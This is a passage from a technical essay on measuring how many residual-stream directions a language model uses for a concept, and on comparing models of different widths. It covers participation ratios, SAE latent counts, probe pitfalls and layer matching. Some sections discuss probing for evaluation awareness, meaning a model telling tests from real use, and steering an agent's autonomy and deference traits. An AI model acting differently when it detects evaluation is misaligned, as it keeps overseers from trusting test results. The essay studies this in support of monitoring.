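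The spread arrangement, which has separate directions for house cats and lions, produces the opposite error. Removing the probe's direction, (1, 1, 0), leaves house cats at (0.5, −0.5, 0) and lions at (−0.5, 0.5, 0). If the two are equally common, their average is zero, the same as for texts with no cat. A least-squares probe then can do no better than a constant guess, so the count is 1 even though the concept has two directions.

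Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, give a general proof that the first of these errors occurs. An invertible mixing of the coordinates loses no information, but it moves the count from one to two even though a single direction remains sufficient. In their simulations, the procedure stopped after one step in all 20 runs without mixing, but took at least two steps in all 20 runs at each of five degrees of mixing.

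They also show that the count becomes stable if the procedure measures angles relative to the covariance of the data. But for a yes-or-no concept and a least-squares probe, each removal then takes out the difference between the two class averages. Once the averages are equal, no least-squares probe predicts better than a constant, so the count is always 1. This version therefore can't measure concentration, and the count without the covariance adjustment mixes up concentration and crowding.

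### Counting the directions that a concept adds

Since a linear probe has only one direction however many the model uses, a count has to come from the examples instead. One can collect n pairs of texts that match except for the concept and subtract one stream from the other, which gives n difference vectors. Averaging the products of their coordinates gives a d × d matrix, (1/n) Σ δδᵀ, where δ is a difference vector. Its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_d are the amounts of squared difference along d perpendicular directions, and the participation ratio then runs over these:

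PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

For an equal mix of house cats and lions, the eigenvalues are ½, ½ and 0, so the ratio is 2. The ratio is 1 in the separate and crowded arrangements. Rotation and widening don't change the ratio, because neither alters lengths or angles.

Real pairs differ in wording too, which inflates the ratio. If the differences were pure noise spread evenly over all coordinates, the ratio would be about nd/(n + d). With 250 pairs, that is 205 at a width of 1,152 and 223 at 2,048. Real activations probably vary along far fewer directions, so it's better to measure the baseline on matched pairs in which neither text has the concept.

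Both models also need to be measured on the same texts. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), a participation ratio of this type was about 4 on one set of prompts and about 14 on another. Architectural details other than width also affect the ratio. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) compared two ways of building a rotation into a model and found ratios of about 54 and 30, against 24 for the baseline model, with almost no difference in language-modelling quality.

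Measures that weigh directions by variance can also mislead. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that predicting the next token took 70–90% of the stream's width in six models, and that the directions with the most variance had no causal effect where the variance was concentrated. A direction can therefore dominate the ratio without affecting the model's behaviour. Removing the leading directions and checking whether the behaviour changes would catch this.

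### Raw counts, shares of the width and excess over chance

A tester can report a count as it is, divide it by d, or compare it with what chance would give. The choice can reverse the result. Suppose that 250 pairs give a participation ratio of 20 in the narrower model and 30 in the wider one, and take evenly spread noise as the baseline:

| | d = 1,152 | d = 2,048 | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
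| Raw ratio | 20 | 30 | Narrow |
| Divided by d | 1.7% | 1.5% | Wide |
| Divided by the baseline | 10% | 13% | Narrow |

The raw ratio is the relevant number for monitoring. Dividing it by d gives the fraction of the stream's dimensions that the concept uses, which matters for questions about capacity. Comparing it with the baseline shows whether the same texts and procedure would have produced a similar number without the concept. Since the claim is that a narrower model uses fewer directions, the raw ratio is the right quantity to compare, provided that it is well below the baseline in both models. For a participation ratio over coordinates, the raw ratio is not useful, and dividing by the baseline of d/3 is the same as dividing by d, up to a constant factor.

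Comparing with chance can reintroduce the scale problem. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) removed concept directions from the streams of 29 models and measured how much this reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept. Removing the concept's own direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. The median ratio between the two reductions was about 2,550.

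But at width d, a random direction accounts for about 1/d of the separation, so the ratio grows with the width. The same 66.3% would give a ratio of about 760 at a width of 1,152 and 1,360 at 2,048. Henry noticed this and relies instead on the concept's direction beating all ten random directions in all 472 cases. That comparison doesn't depend on width, but it can't rank models that all score 100%. For ranking, subtracting the random effect works better than dividing by it, because 0.07 points hardly matter against 66.

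### Counting latents

The remaining measures use the latents of an SAE, so they depend on its dictionary. Rotating the stream and the SAE's directions together leaves the latents' activations unchanged, so these measures do not depend on the axes.

The k-sparse probe gives a curve A(k), which is the best accuracy it can reach with k latents. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used such curves on individual neurons, which have natural axes because each neuron applies its own nonlinearity. A curve computed on the coordinates of the residual stream would change with every rotation of those coordinates.

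Models whose ordinary probes differ in accuracy can be compared by the share of the ordinary probe's advantage over guessing that a smaller probe recovers. For a balanced yes-or-no concept, this share is (A(k) − ½) / (A_full − ½), where A_full is the accuracy of a probe on the whole stream. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, the best single latents for answerability reached about 80% accuracy and the ordinary probe about 90%, so one latent recovered about three quarters of the advantage. Adding latents improved accuracy on questions of the same kind as the training questions, but on other kinds the combinations did no better than the best single latent. The number of latents needed to detect a concept therefore depends on the test questions as well as the model.

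The other measure counts how many latents are needed to reconstruct most of a given direction. A study of steering vectors shows that this count needs careful handling.

### A worked case: steering vectors in a 35-billion-parameter model

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, worked with Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters (about 3 of 35 billion) on any one token, and its residual stream is 2,048 wide. For each of five behavioural traits, Yap wrote pairs of prompts meant to bring out the trait strongly or weakly, and trained a linear probe on the SAE latents to tell them apart. The steering vector is the sum of the latents' directions, each multiplied by its probe weight: v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

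Yap then counted how many of the 16,384 latents account for a given share of each vector's squared norm. The last column gives the effect of steering on how often the model used tools other than asking the user, in standard deviations, for the best setting:

| Trait | Layer | Latents for 50% | Latents for 90% | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22 | 48 | 228 | 1.04 |
| Deference | 15 | 70 | 340 | 0.80 |
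| Persistence | 23 | 77 | 339 | 0.28 |
| Risk calibration | 21 | 83 | 403 | 0.00 |
| Tool use | 21 | 113 | 462 | 0.39 |

Yap calls all five directions extremely sparse because less than 1% of the latents account for half of each. Random weights on all 16,384 latents are too weak a baseline for this claim. They would need about 2,030 latents to reach half the squared weight, far more than 48, but they also assume that every latent is usable. The SAEs allow only 64 active latents per token (96 at layer 15), and the type of probe that Yap used gives zero weight to any latent that is never active on the training prompts. Those prompts came from a limited set of templates, so the number of usable latents was probably much smaller than 16,384. A fairer baseline would be to shuffle the "strong" and "weak" labels, train the probe again and repeat the count. If shuffled labels also gave about 50 latents,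 the number would reflect the SAE and the prompts rather than the trait.

The count is also ambiguous. In a 2,048-wide stream, 16,384 directions can't all be at right angles, so the latents' squared weights don't generally add up to the vector's squared norm. For example, two latents with weights of 1 and a cosine of 0.6 produce a vector with a squared norm of 3.2, while their squared weights add up to 2. Yap describes the count as a share of the vector's squared norm in one place and of "probe variance" in another. Anyone repeating the measurement should say which they used. The sum of squared weights is easier to define because it gives each latent an unambiguous share.

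The autonomy and tool-use vectors come from different SAEs at different layers, so the comparison between their 48 and 113 latents is weaker than it looks. The size of the gap also depends on the cut-off. Tool use needs 2.4 times as many latents as autonomy at 50%, but 1.9 times as many at 95% (595 against 315).

Risk calibration and tool use are easier to compare because they share an SAE and their probes fit almost equally well. Risk calibration is more concentrated, with 83 latents against 113, yet its vector did not change the model's behavior in any useful way. The five traits give little support to Yap's suggestion that concentration may explain why the autonomy vector works so well. Tool use had the least concentrated vector and still steered the model, while the more concentrated vectors for persistence and risk calibration did not.

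Each of the five vectors is a single direction in the residual stream. The numbers 48 and 113 are counts of the entries from a particular dictionary needed to build that direction. A count of 48 for autonomy does not mean that the model itself spreads autonomy over 48 directions, and data from one model can't show whether a narrower one would need fewer.

### Which measures to report

I would not use the coordinate counts, the Gini coefficient or the number of removals to compare widths. That leaves a short list, to report for every concept in every model:

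1. The accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, to establish that the concept is there to be measured.
2. The participation ratio of the difference vectors, as a raw number next to its measured baseline. This should be the main result because it comes closest to counting the directions that the model uses for the concept.
3. The k-sparse curve over SAE latents, from k = 1 upwards, with a second curve for shuffled labels. It shows whether someone who works with an SAE would find the concept in one place or in many.

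It is also useful to report the number of latents needed to reach 50% and 90% of the squared probe weight, provided the same shuffled baseline is reported with them. These counts describe the probe's direction, while the k-sparse curve shows how accurately the latents predict the concept. The two measures can differ because a long tail of small weights may add little accuracy.

The tester should fix the main measure, the texts and the cut-offs before looking at any results. In the example with ratios of 20 and 30, a tester who chose the normalization after seeing the results could rank either model as more concentrated.

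## Choosing models that match in parameter count and differ in width

A good measure of concentration can show that two models differ, but not that width caused the difference. Models with the same parameter count but different widths always differ in depth too, so depth could also be the cause.

### Counting the parameters

A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Standard attention uses four d × d matrices (for queries, keys, values and outputs), which hold 4d² parameters. The feed-forward part of most recent models uses three matrices of size d × f, where f is the number of neurons. With f = 8d/3, those matrices hold 8d² parameters, so the whole layer has 12d².

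Outside the layers, the model has a table with one vector of d numbers for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. A second table of the same size turns the final stream into predictions. With L layers, the total is

N ≈ 12Ld² + 2Vd

The first term is the number of parameters in the backbone, and the second is the number in the embeddings. The formula assumes that the combined width of a layer's attention heads equals the width of the stream, that f is 8d/3, and that the input and output embedding tables are separate. It omits the few parameters in the normalization steps. Many small models use one table for both input and output, which makes the second term Vd.

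Leaving the embeddings aside, the formula confirms that half the width takes four times as many layers, because 12 · 4L · (d/2)² = 12Ld². With the embeddings included it takes even more, since a narrower model also has smaller tables and can spend the difference on layers. The two ends of the main series in DepthBench, which has a vocabulary of 50,280 tokens, show the size of this effect:

| | Wide model | Narrow model |
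|---|---|---|
| Width | 1,216 | 640 |
| Layers | 16 | 70 |
| Backbone, 12Ld² | 284 million | 344 million |
| Embeddings, 2Vd | 122 million | 64 million |
| Total | 406 million | 408 million |
| Embedding share | 30% | 16% |

The total parameter counts agree to within 1%, but the narrow model has 21% more parameters in its layers. If it had the same number of layer parameters as the wide model, it would have only 58 layers.

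The models also differ in smaller ways. Wang and colleagues gave every model 16 attention heads per layer, so each head has 76 coordinates in the wide model and 40 in the narrow one, while the total number of heads rises from 256 to 1,120. The narrow model also has about 120,000 feed-forward neurons, compared with 52,000 in the wide one.

### What to hold equal

"The same size" can mean several things, and each gives the 1,216-wide model a different partner. The compute column below counts the operations per token in a forward pass during training, on texts of 2,048 tokens as in DepthBench:

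| Held equal | Layers at width 640 | Backbone | Total | Compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (the wide model, 16 layers) | – | 284 million | 406 million | 770 million |
| Total parameters | 70 | 344 million | 408 million | 936 million |
| Backbone | 58 | 285 million | 349 million | 787 million |
| Compute | 57 | 280 million | 345 million | 774 million |

The compute figures come from Wang and colleagues' operation counts, which total 24Ld² + 2TLd + 2Vd per token for texts of length T. The first term is proportional to the backbone. The second term, for comparing tokens with one another, scales with Ld instead of Ld², so it grows when a model trades width for depth. Models with equal backbones can therefore differ in compute. In this example their compute is nearly equal because the narrow model's smaller output table offsets most of its extra attention. With texts of 4,096 tokens,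 compute would match at 52 layers.

Taken literally, "with the same number of parameters" refers to the total. I would still match mainly on the backbone, since the embeddings take no part in the computation between the first layer and the last, and use the total as a check. DepthBench allows both. A second series holds the backbone near 300 million parameters, from 1,248 wide with 16 layers to 544 wide with 84 layers, while the total falls from 425 to 354 million. If a narrower stream goes with more concentration in both series, the embeddings can't explain the result.

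Mixture-of-experts models can be matched on either total or active parameters. Yap's 35-billion-parameter model has a residual stream the same width as that of Llama 3.2 1B, a dense model with about 1.2 billion parameters. Matching on active parameters comes closer to matching on compute, but neither count makes the two designs comparable, so it is simpler to leave mixture-of-experts models out.

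The last candidate is loss. A model that predicts text less well may also have learned the concept less well, which could change how many directions it uses. In the standard design, the loss rose from 2.759 at 16 layers to 2.782 at 32. A tester could compare the narrow model with an earlier checkpoint of the wide one that had the same loss, though that checkpoint would have seen less text. This works best as a second comparison. If the narrow model differs from the finished wide model but not from the earlier checkpoint, the difference probably comes more from how well the models learned than from width.

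### Ready-made pairs

The test that takes the least compute uses two existing models. Google's Gemma 3 1B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B look like a natural pair because both are labelled 1B and their widths are very different. The figures below follow from the models' published configurations. Each model uses a single embedding table for both input and output.

| | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
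| Width | 1,152 | 2,048 |
| Layers | 26 | 16 |
| Feed-forward neurons per coordinate of width | 6 | 4 |
| Vocabulary | 262,144 | 128,256 |
| Embeddings | 302 million | 263 million |
| Backbone | 698 million | 973 million |
| Total | 1,000 million | 1,236 million |
| Embedding share | 30% | 21% |

Llama has 24% more parameters than Gemma in total and 39% more in its layers. The formula also underestimates the size of both models' layers, because their feed-forward parts are larger than it assumes. A layer has about 20d² parameters in Gemma and 14.5d² in Llama, which makes the difference in depth smaller. Under the formula, a 1,152-wide model would need about 51 layers to match a 2,048-wide one with 16, but Gemma has 26. However, the two models also differ in feed-forward ratio.

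The companies also used different training data and different post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Meta made its model by pruning the 4,096-wide Llama 3.1 8B and then training the pruned model further. The tokenizers also differ, so the same sentence can have different numbers of tokens in the two models, and its last token may not cover the same letters.

Any result would have at least half a dozen possible explanations besides width, so the pair is useful for trying out the method but not for testing the claim. Choosing two models from the same family removes some of the other differences between the models but brings back the largest one, parameter count, because developers usually increase it together with width and depth.

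### Models trained for the purpose

A tester can instead use models trained to differ only in shape. Wang and colleagues have released checkpoints from DepthBench, so the tester may not need to train anything. The main series covers seven widths at about 400 million parameters. All the models use the same tokenizer and feed-forward ratio, and were trained on about 8 billion tokens of educational web text.

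Only some of the ten designs in DepthBench suit this question. The two that kept improving as the models got narrower, hyper-connections and attention residuals, do not. Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes the state for one token as a D × N matrix, where D is the width and N is the number of streams. DepthBench uses four streams, so its 640-wide hyper-connection model carries 2,560 numbers per token. Attention residuals let each layer take a weighted mixture of all earlier outputs, so there is no single running sum to measure. A test of the claim should use the standard design, in which the residual stream has one width.

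These models are small and have seen little text. A 400-million-parameter model should represent the language or topic of a passage, but probably not more complex behaviour such as deception. DepthBench also has three models with about 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens:

| Width | Layers | Backbone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 28 | 1.409 billion | 1.615 billion |
| 1,728 | 40 | 1.433 billion | 1.607 billion |
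| 1,504 | 54 | 1.466 billion | 1.617 billion |

Here the total parameter counts agree to within 1% and the backbone parameter counts to within about 4%, a closer match than in the smaller series. But the narrowest stream is 73% as wide as the widest, compared with 53% in the smaller series, so any effect of width would be harder to see.

### Separating width from depth

Even a perfectly matched series varies depth L along with width d. Suppose that a concept's participation ratio is proportional to dᵇLᶜ, where b is the effect of width and c the effect of depth. For backbones of equal parameter count, L is proportional to 1/d². The participation ratio is then proportional to d^(b − 2c), so the series can only measure b − 2c.

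The series can hide an effect of width or suggest one that doesn't exist. If b is 0.2 and c is 0.1, the two effects cancel and the series shows no trend, even though width matters. If b is 0 and c is 0.1, halving the width raises the ratio by 15%, even though width itself has no effect.

Two further sweeps can estimate b and c separately, one over width at fixed depth and one over depth at fixed width. Published work seldom includes both, though the architecture study in *Falcon Perception* (2026), a report on a vision-language model, pairs a width sweep at fixed depth with a depth–width trade-off at fixed compute. These sweeps also change model size, a problem that affected Sarkar and Deka's distilled students too. Doubling the width at fixed depth quadruples the backbone's parameter count, so b includes any effects of the larger size.

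With a fixed layer design, nobody can vary width while holding both depth and size constant, since 12Ld² ties the three together. The way out is to change the layer:

| Design | Held constant | What changes besides width |
|---|---|---|
| Width sweep | Depth | Size |
| Matched-budget sweep | Size | Depth |
| Larger feed-forward part | Depth and size | Feed-forward ratio |
| Width that varies by layer | Depth and size | Width of the other layers |

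A depth sweep at fixed width is missing from the table because it measures only the effect of depth, along with size.

The third design starts from the 1,216-wide model with 16 layers, which has 17.7 million parameters per layer. A 640-wide layer would need about 8,390 feed-forward neurons to match that, or 13 per coordinate instead of 2.7. That shape is extreme and might train badly. At Gemma's ratio of 6 neurons per coordinate, the matching width is about 900, so the stream is 26% narrower while depth and backbone size stay the same. If the narrower model is more concentrated both here and in the matched-budget series, depth is unlikely to be the cause.

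### Models whose width varies by layer

The fourth design varies the width from layer to layer. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) compared several such shapes, matching each to a constant-width baseline in depth and parameter count. The best shape was wide at both ends and narrowest at about three quarters of the depth, where it was 30% as wide as the baseline. In their 2-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers and a baseline width of 1,600, the narrowest layer works on 480 coordinates.

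However, the residual stream in these models stays the same width throughout. The narrowest layer reads from and writes to 480 coordinates, and the rest bypass it until a later layer is wide enough to use them. The full stream is as wide as the widest layer, which has to be wider than the baseline to make up for the narrow ones. I estimate from the width schedule that the full stream has about 3,000 coordinates, nearly twice the baseline. A probe on the full stream at the narrowest layer can therefore detect concepts in coordinates that the layer does not read.

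Wu and colleagues measured how evenly the variance of the residual stream spreads over its directions. They report that in the middle layers the variance collapsed onto very few directions in the constant-width model but not in the variable-width model. But the measurement covers all variance and doesn't isolate any particular concept, and the stream whose variance collapsed was the wider of the two.

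One of their side experiments, on models with 500 million parameters, is closer to what the test needs. This version fills the returning coordinates with zeros instead of their old values, so everything outside the narrow part is lost and the stream really is narrower. Its best loss was 3.124, compared with 3.138 for the constant-width model and 3.099 for the main design. A tester could train this version and a constant-width model with equal depth and parameter count, then compare concentration at the narrowest layer with concentration at the same layer of the constant-width model. The models would still differ in the wide layers at both ends, but this is probably the best available way to narrow a stream without making the model deeper.

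### Learning rates, seeds and the number of widths

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters, and a bad choice can easily hide the effect of shape. In DepthBench, halving the learning rate lowered one variant's loss from 3.84 to 2.91, while the difference in loss between 16 and 32 layers in the standard design was only 0.02.

Tuning the learning rate separately for each shape avoids unfair comparisons but can introduce a new difference between models, since Wang and colleagues found that the learning rate significantly affects the representations a model learns. This problem did not arise in their 400-million-parameter series, where they tried four rates at each shape and the same one was best for every shape of the standard design. If tuning picks different rates for two widths, the tester should train both widths at both rates and check whether concentration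 changes with the rate alone. Wu and colleagues instead used maximal update parametrization, which adjusts initial weights and step sizes so that a single setting works across widths. Its basic form covers width but not depth, so a series that varies both still needs some tuning.

Two models with the same shape also differ if their random seeds give them different starting weights. Suppose that the participation ratio of a concept varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4. The difference between two single models then has a standard deviation of 5.7, so a gap between 20 and 30 is only 1.8 standard deviations. With three seeds at each width, the same gap between the averages is 3.1 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs for DepthBench, so the true spread between its seeds is unknown. Repeated runs are practical at this size, because training a 400-million-parameter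 model on 8 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly two days on a single A100 GPU at 40% of its peak speed, though the deepest models run less efficiently.

The test still needs more widths, even with more seeds at each width. If width had no effect, two models of different widths would still come out in the predicted order half the time, while five would do so one time in 120.

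The trend may also not be a straight line. A recent dispute about evaluation awareness, meaning information in the stream that separates test prompts from real use, shows how much this matters. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) argued for a steady increase with model size, based mostly on one or two sizes per family. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The score below is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation:

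| Parameters | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.792 | 0.690 | 0.754 | 0.730 |

Comparing only the 0.5 and 3 billion parameter models would have shown a clear rise, and comparing only the 3 and 7 billion parameter models would have shown a clear fall. I would want at least five widths, with three seeds each for the narrowest and the widest.

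### Which layers to compare

There is no obvious way to pair the layers of a 16-layer model with those of a 70-layer model. The simplest rule is to match them by relative depth, which pairs layer 8 of the first with layer 35 of the second. A tester can choose this rule in advance, but it assumes that both models form a concept at the same fraction of their depth.

The best layer for evaluation awareness doesn't always stay at the same relative depth. In Gemma 2, Manek found it at 89% of the depth in the 2-billion-parameter model and 30% in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen 2.5, it moved from 97% at 3 billion parameters to 2% at 14 billion. In Llama 3.2, it was near the middle in both sizes. These models differ in size, so the results don't show that shape moves the best layer at a fixed size, but they make it risky to assume the same relative depth by default.

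The earliest of these peaks are somewhat suspect. Manek recorded the stream just before each layer, so the 14-billion-parameter model's peak, at layer 1 of 48, is in the token embeddings, before any layer has combined information from different tokens. A probe there can only detect which words a prompt contains. The simpler explanation for this model's peak is that the words alone separate the two kinds of prompt fairly well, though Manek suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly.

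A second option is to use the layer where the probe works best in each model, but these layers can reflect different stages of processing. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracked seven concepts through 35 models by measuring how far apart the average streams were for texts with and without a concept, relative to the spread within each group. This separation often had several peaks, and a concept formed over 2.2 ranges of layers on average. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the separation for credibility peaked at layers 9 and 45.

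When a concept had both a shallow and a deep peak, the directions at the two peaks had average cosines of 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. If the best layer is the shallow peak in the narrow model and the deep peak in the wide model, the tester is comparing two different encodings of the concept and may attribute the difference to width.

Relative depth doesn't solve this either. Henry checked whether the seven concepts form in the same order in different models and found almost no agreement, with a median rank correlation of 0.05 over 29 models. The correlation was 0.43 under a different rule for choosing the main peak, and 0.40 in a companion study with 17 concepts. The first version of the paper gave 0.47 for the seven concepts, but Henry could not reproduce it. It seems likely that concepts have a moderate tendency to form in the same order, but the tendency is too weak to use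 for pairing individual layers.

The best layer also depends on the concept and on noise. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), the best layers for three labels in Qwen 3 8B, which has 36 layers, were 20, 26 and 36. For one of these labels, accuracy fluctuated between 0.88 and 0.92 over the first eleven layers, so small errors could easily change which of those layers scores highest.

Deeper models have an extra advantage when each model is scored at its most accurate layer, because they have more layers to pick from. If every layer had the same true accuracy and the measurement errors were independent, the highest of 16 measured accuracies would exceed the true value by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, and the highest of 70 by about 2.4. Real errors at neighbouring layers are similar, which makes this difference smaller but doesn't remove it. The tester should choose the layer on one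 set of texts and measure accuracy on another.

I would therefore plot every measure against relative depth and compare the whole profiles. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) shows how much a comparison at a single layer can miss. Probe accuracy in Gemma 2 2B levelled off at about 0.82 around the fifth layer, while in Pythia 12B it kept rising slowly through the layers. The random baselines also differed, at about 0.50 and 0.69, so the curves can only be compared relative to their own baselines.

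The tester can measure the 16-layer model at every layer and the 70-layer model at the 16 layers closest to the same relative depths (4, 9, 13, 18 and so on up to 70). This gives both models the same number of chances to produce a high value. A reasonable summary is the average participation ratio over all depths where probe accuracy is within two percentage points of that model's best. If the two profiles have the same shape but one is shifted in depth, comparing them at equal relative depth would make the shift look like a difference in concentration. The average is less affected by such a shift.

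Layers can be paired using measurements from the models. Wang and colleagues decoded a prediction from the stream at each layer and measured its distance from the model's final prediction. In the standard design, this distance shrank steadily with depth, so one could pair layers that are equally far from the final prediction. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) learns which layers of two models correspond, without requiring one-to-one pairs.

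Similarity scores between activations need more care. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) discusses earlier work in which centered kernel alignment, a common score, tended to be higher for wider models, and even for wide matrices of random numbers. The score may still help to choose among the layers of two given models, because each model has the same width at every layer. But it can't show whether a 640-wide model corresponds to the 1,216-wide one as well as a 960-wide model does.

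## Measuring a concept with linear probes

The test starts with linear probes because they need only labelled texts and the model's activations. They show whether the concept can be read from a weighted sum of activation coordinates in every model in the series. With some extra steps, the same activations can also help estimate how many directions carry the concept.

### From labelled texts to a direction

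The texts with and without the concept should differ in as little else as possible. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100% accuracy at layer 32, and a test against 5,000 random relabellings gave p < 0.0002. But differences in format explained all of the separation. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with format as well as with reasoning, so such a test can't show which one the probes detected. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore adds a second control, the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts. For answerability, this classifier could use word counts and question length.

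The tester then has to choose which token's vector to record. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for a word's dictionary form and grammatical form, using the last token of any word the tokenizer had split. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, averaged over the tokens that describe an object. Averaging over T tokens with independent noise divides the noise by √T. Since crowding shows up as noise, averaging can hide it, so a comparison of widths should use a single token at the same position in every model.

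Activations need normalising because their scale differs between models. Li and Subramani report that the largest activations in the middle layers reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but stay around 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The same penalty on the probe's weights therefore has very different effects in the two models. Standardising each coordinate separately deals with outliers but ties the probe to the stream's arbitrary axes. It is safer to subtract the average vector and divide the whole stream by one number, its root-mean-square distance from that average. Both should be computed on the training texts only.

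There are two common ways to find the direction. The simpler one is the difference of class means, w = μ₁ − μ₀. The other is regularised logistic regression, which chooses w and a constant b to minimise

(1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + λ|w|²

where N is the number of examples, yᵢ is +1 for texts with the concept and −1 for the rest, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. On matched texts, the difference of means estimates the direction in which the model writes the concept. Logistic regression can also turn away from concepts that interfere, as the probe for "cat" did in the crowded arrangement. It is worth reporting both, because a larger gap between their accuracies in the narrower model would point to more crowding there.

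Finally, the tester measures accuracy on new texts. Related examples should stay on the same side of the data split, as Liang and colleagues did with all examples from the same technical drawing. A second test set should come from a different source, topic or format, to detect probes that have learned a template. The tester should choose λ and the layer on a third set.

### What high accuracy leaves open

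Probes are often too accurate to be useful for ranking models. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) probed the residual stream for 164 concepts at several stages of a model's training. Median accuracy was 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and 0.999 at the end, with at least 145 concepts at 0.99 or above. Two models of different widths could both score 0.999 on a concept but store it quite differently.

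High accuracy also doesn't reveal how many directions carry a concept, since a linear probe always uses just one. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) argues that comparing probes can reveal the number. On 400 examples of reasoning and factual recall, probes restricted to one direction matched a probe on all 1,024 coordinates to four decimal places. The paper reasons that if several directions carried the distinction, the full probe would combine them and do better.

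But a weighted sum of several directions is itself one direction, so a single probe could detect both house cats and lions. The difference of class means is such a sum. The match therefore shows that one number is enough to classify these 400 examples, which is close to how the paper limits its claim, but it isn't evidence that the model uses one direction.

Probe accuracy can also stay high while the geometry of the stream changes. Li and Subramani found that in some models a few directions held nearly all the variance in the middle layers. Probes remained accurate in those layers, but steering worked less well.

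### Accuracy against the number of directions

To detect a concept spread over several directions, the tester has to limit which directions the probe can use. The difference vectors from matched pairs, which gave the participation ratio, also provide an ordered list of directions. The tester projects the stream onto the first k directions, trains a probe on those k numbers, and repeats this for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Unlike a curve over coordinates, the resulting curve of probe accuracy against k does not change when the stream is rotated.

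Suppose half the texts mention no cat, 30% mention house cats and 20% mention lions, and the model has a separate direction for each animal. The house-cat direction is first on the list. A probe that uses only this direction misses every mention of lions and is 80% accurate. Adding the second direction raises its accuracy to 100%. If both animals shared a direction, the probe would reach 100% with one direction (k = 1).

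Crowding can also make the curve rise slowly. A probe on k directions can't use the rest of the stream to cancel other concepts, so it may fall short of the full probe even when the concept has only one direction. Matched pairs mostly cancel the other concepts, so the participation ratio helps to explain a slow rise. A ratio near 1 suggests crowding, while a high ratio suggests that the concept is spread out. The tester should find the directions on one set of texts, and train and test the probes on others.

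### Removing a direction and retraining

The alternative is iterative nullspace projection, the repeated removal and retraining described earlier. Each round replaces every vector x with x − (w·x)w/|w|², which removes the component along w. In the version that *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) describes, the rounds end when the probes do no better than always guessing the most common label.

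The number of rounds depends on both concentration and crowding, but the accuracy after each round is still useful to someone building a monitor, because it shows whether a second probe could detect the concept without the first direction. These accuracies also depend on the procedure. Jin and colleagues studied an image and video dataset in which the score after one removal was 0.827 with ordinary angles and 0.586 with angles adjusted for the covariance of the data (0.5 is chance).

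Small samples add a bias that depends on width. Jin and colleagues simulated vectors with 1,024 coordinates, where the label depended only on the first, so removing one direction should have been enough to remove the label information. They estimated that direction as the difference of class means, removed it from the vectors, and trained a new probe. The new probe scored 0.881 when the estimate came from 100 examples, and still scored 0.572 when it came from 8,000.

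The cause is error in the estimated direction. In this simulation, the true means differ by 1.60 along the first coordinate, and the estimate has an error with variance 4/N along every coordinate. The share of the concept's variance that survives the removal is then about

(4d/N) / (2.55 + 4d/N)

which is 94% for 100 examples and 17% for 8,000. With 3,000 examples, it would be 38% at a width of 1,152 and 52% at 2,048. The wider model would need more rounds although both models use exactly one direction. This error favours the claim under test, so a tester who ignores it could easily report that the narrower model concentrates concepts.

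Using more examples in the wider model reduces the bias. The tester should also find the directions on one set of texts, retrain the probe on a second, and measure its accuracy on a third. The results should then be compared with those from removing the same number of random directions.

### The sample-size trap

The same problem affects ordinary probes. Cover's theorem, published in 1965, gives the probability that a linear classifier can separate N points whose labels come from coin tosses:

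P = 2^−(N−1) · Σ C(N − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d

C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1. P is therefore the chance of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. P is exactly one half when N = 2(d + 1), close to 1 when N is well below that number, and close to 0 when N is well above it. The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no flat surface of dimension d − 1 contains more than d of them.

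With 3,000 examples, the expected number of heads is about 1,500, with a standard deviation of 27. A width of 2,048 is 20 standard deviations above the mean, so a probe can almost certainly fit the random labels perfectly. At a width of 1,152, nearly 13 standard deviations below the mean, a probe almost certainly can't.

Held-out accuracy on random labels is 50% at either width, which makes the problem look harmless. But sample size also affects held-out accuracy on a real concept. Suppose that the texts with and without the concept form two bell-shaped clouds of equal size whose centres are Δ standard deviations apart. For an unpenalised least-squares probe, the standard large-sample approximation is

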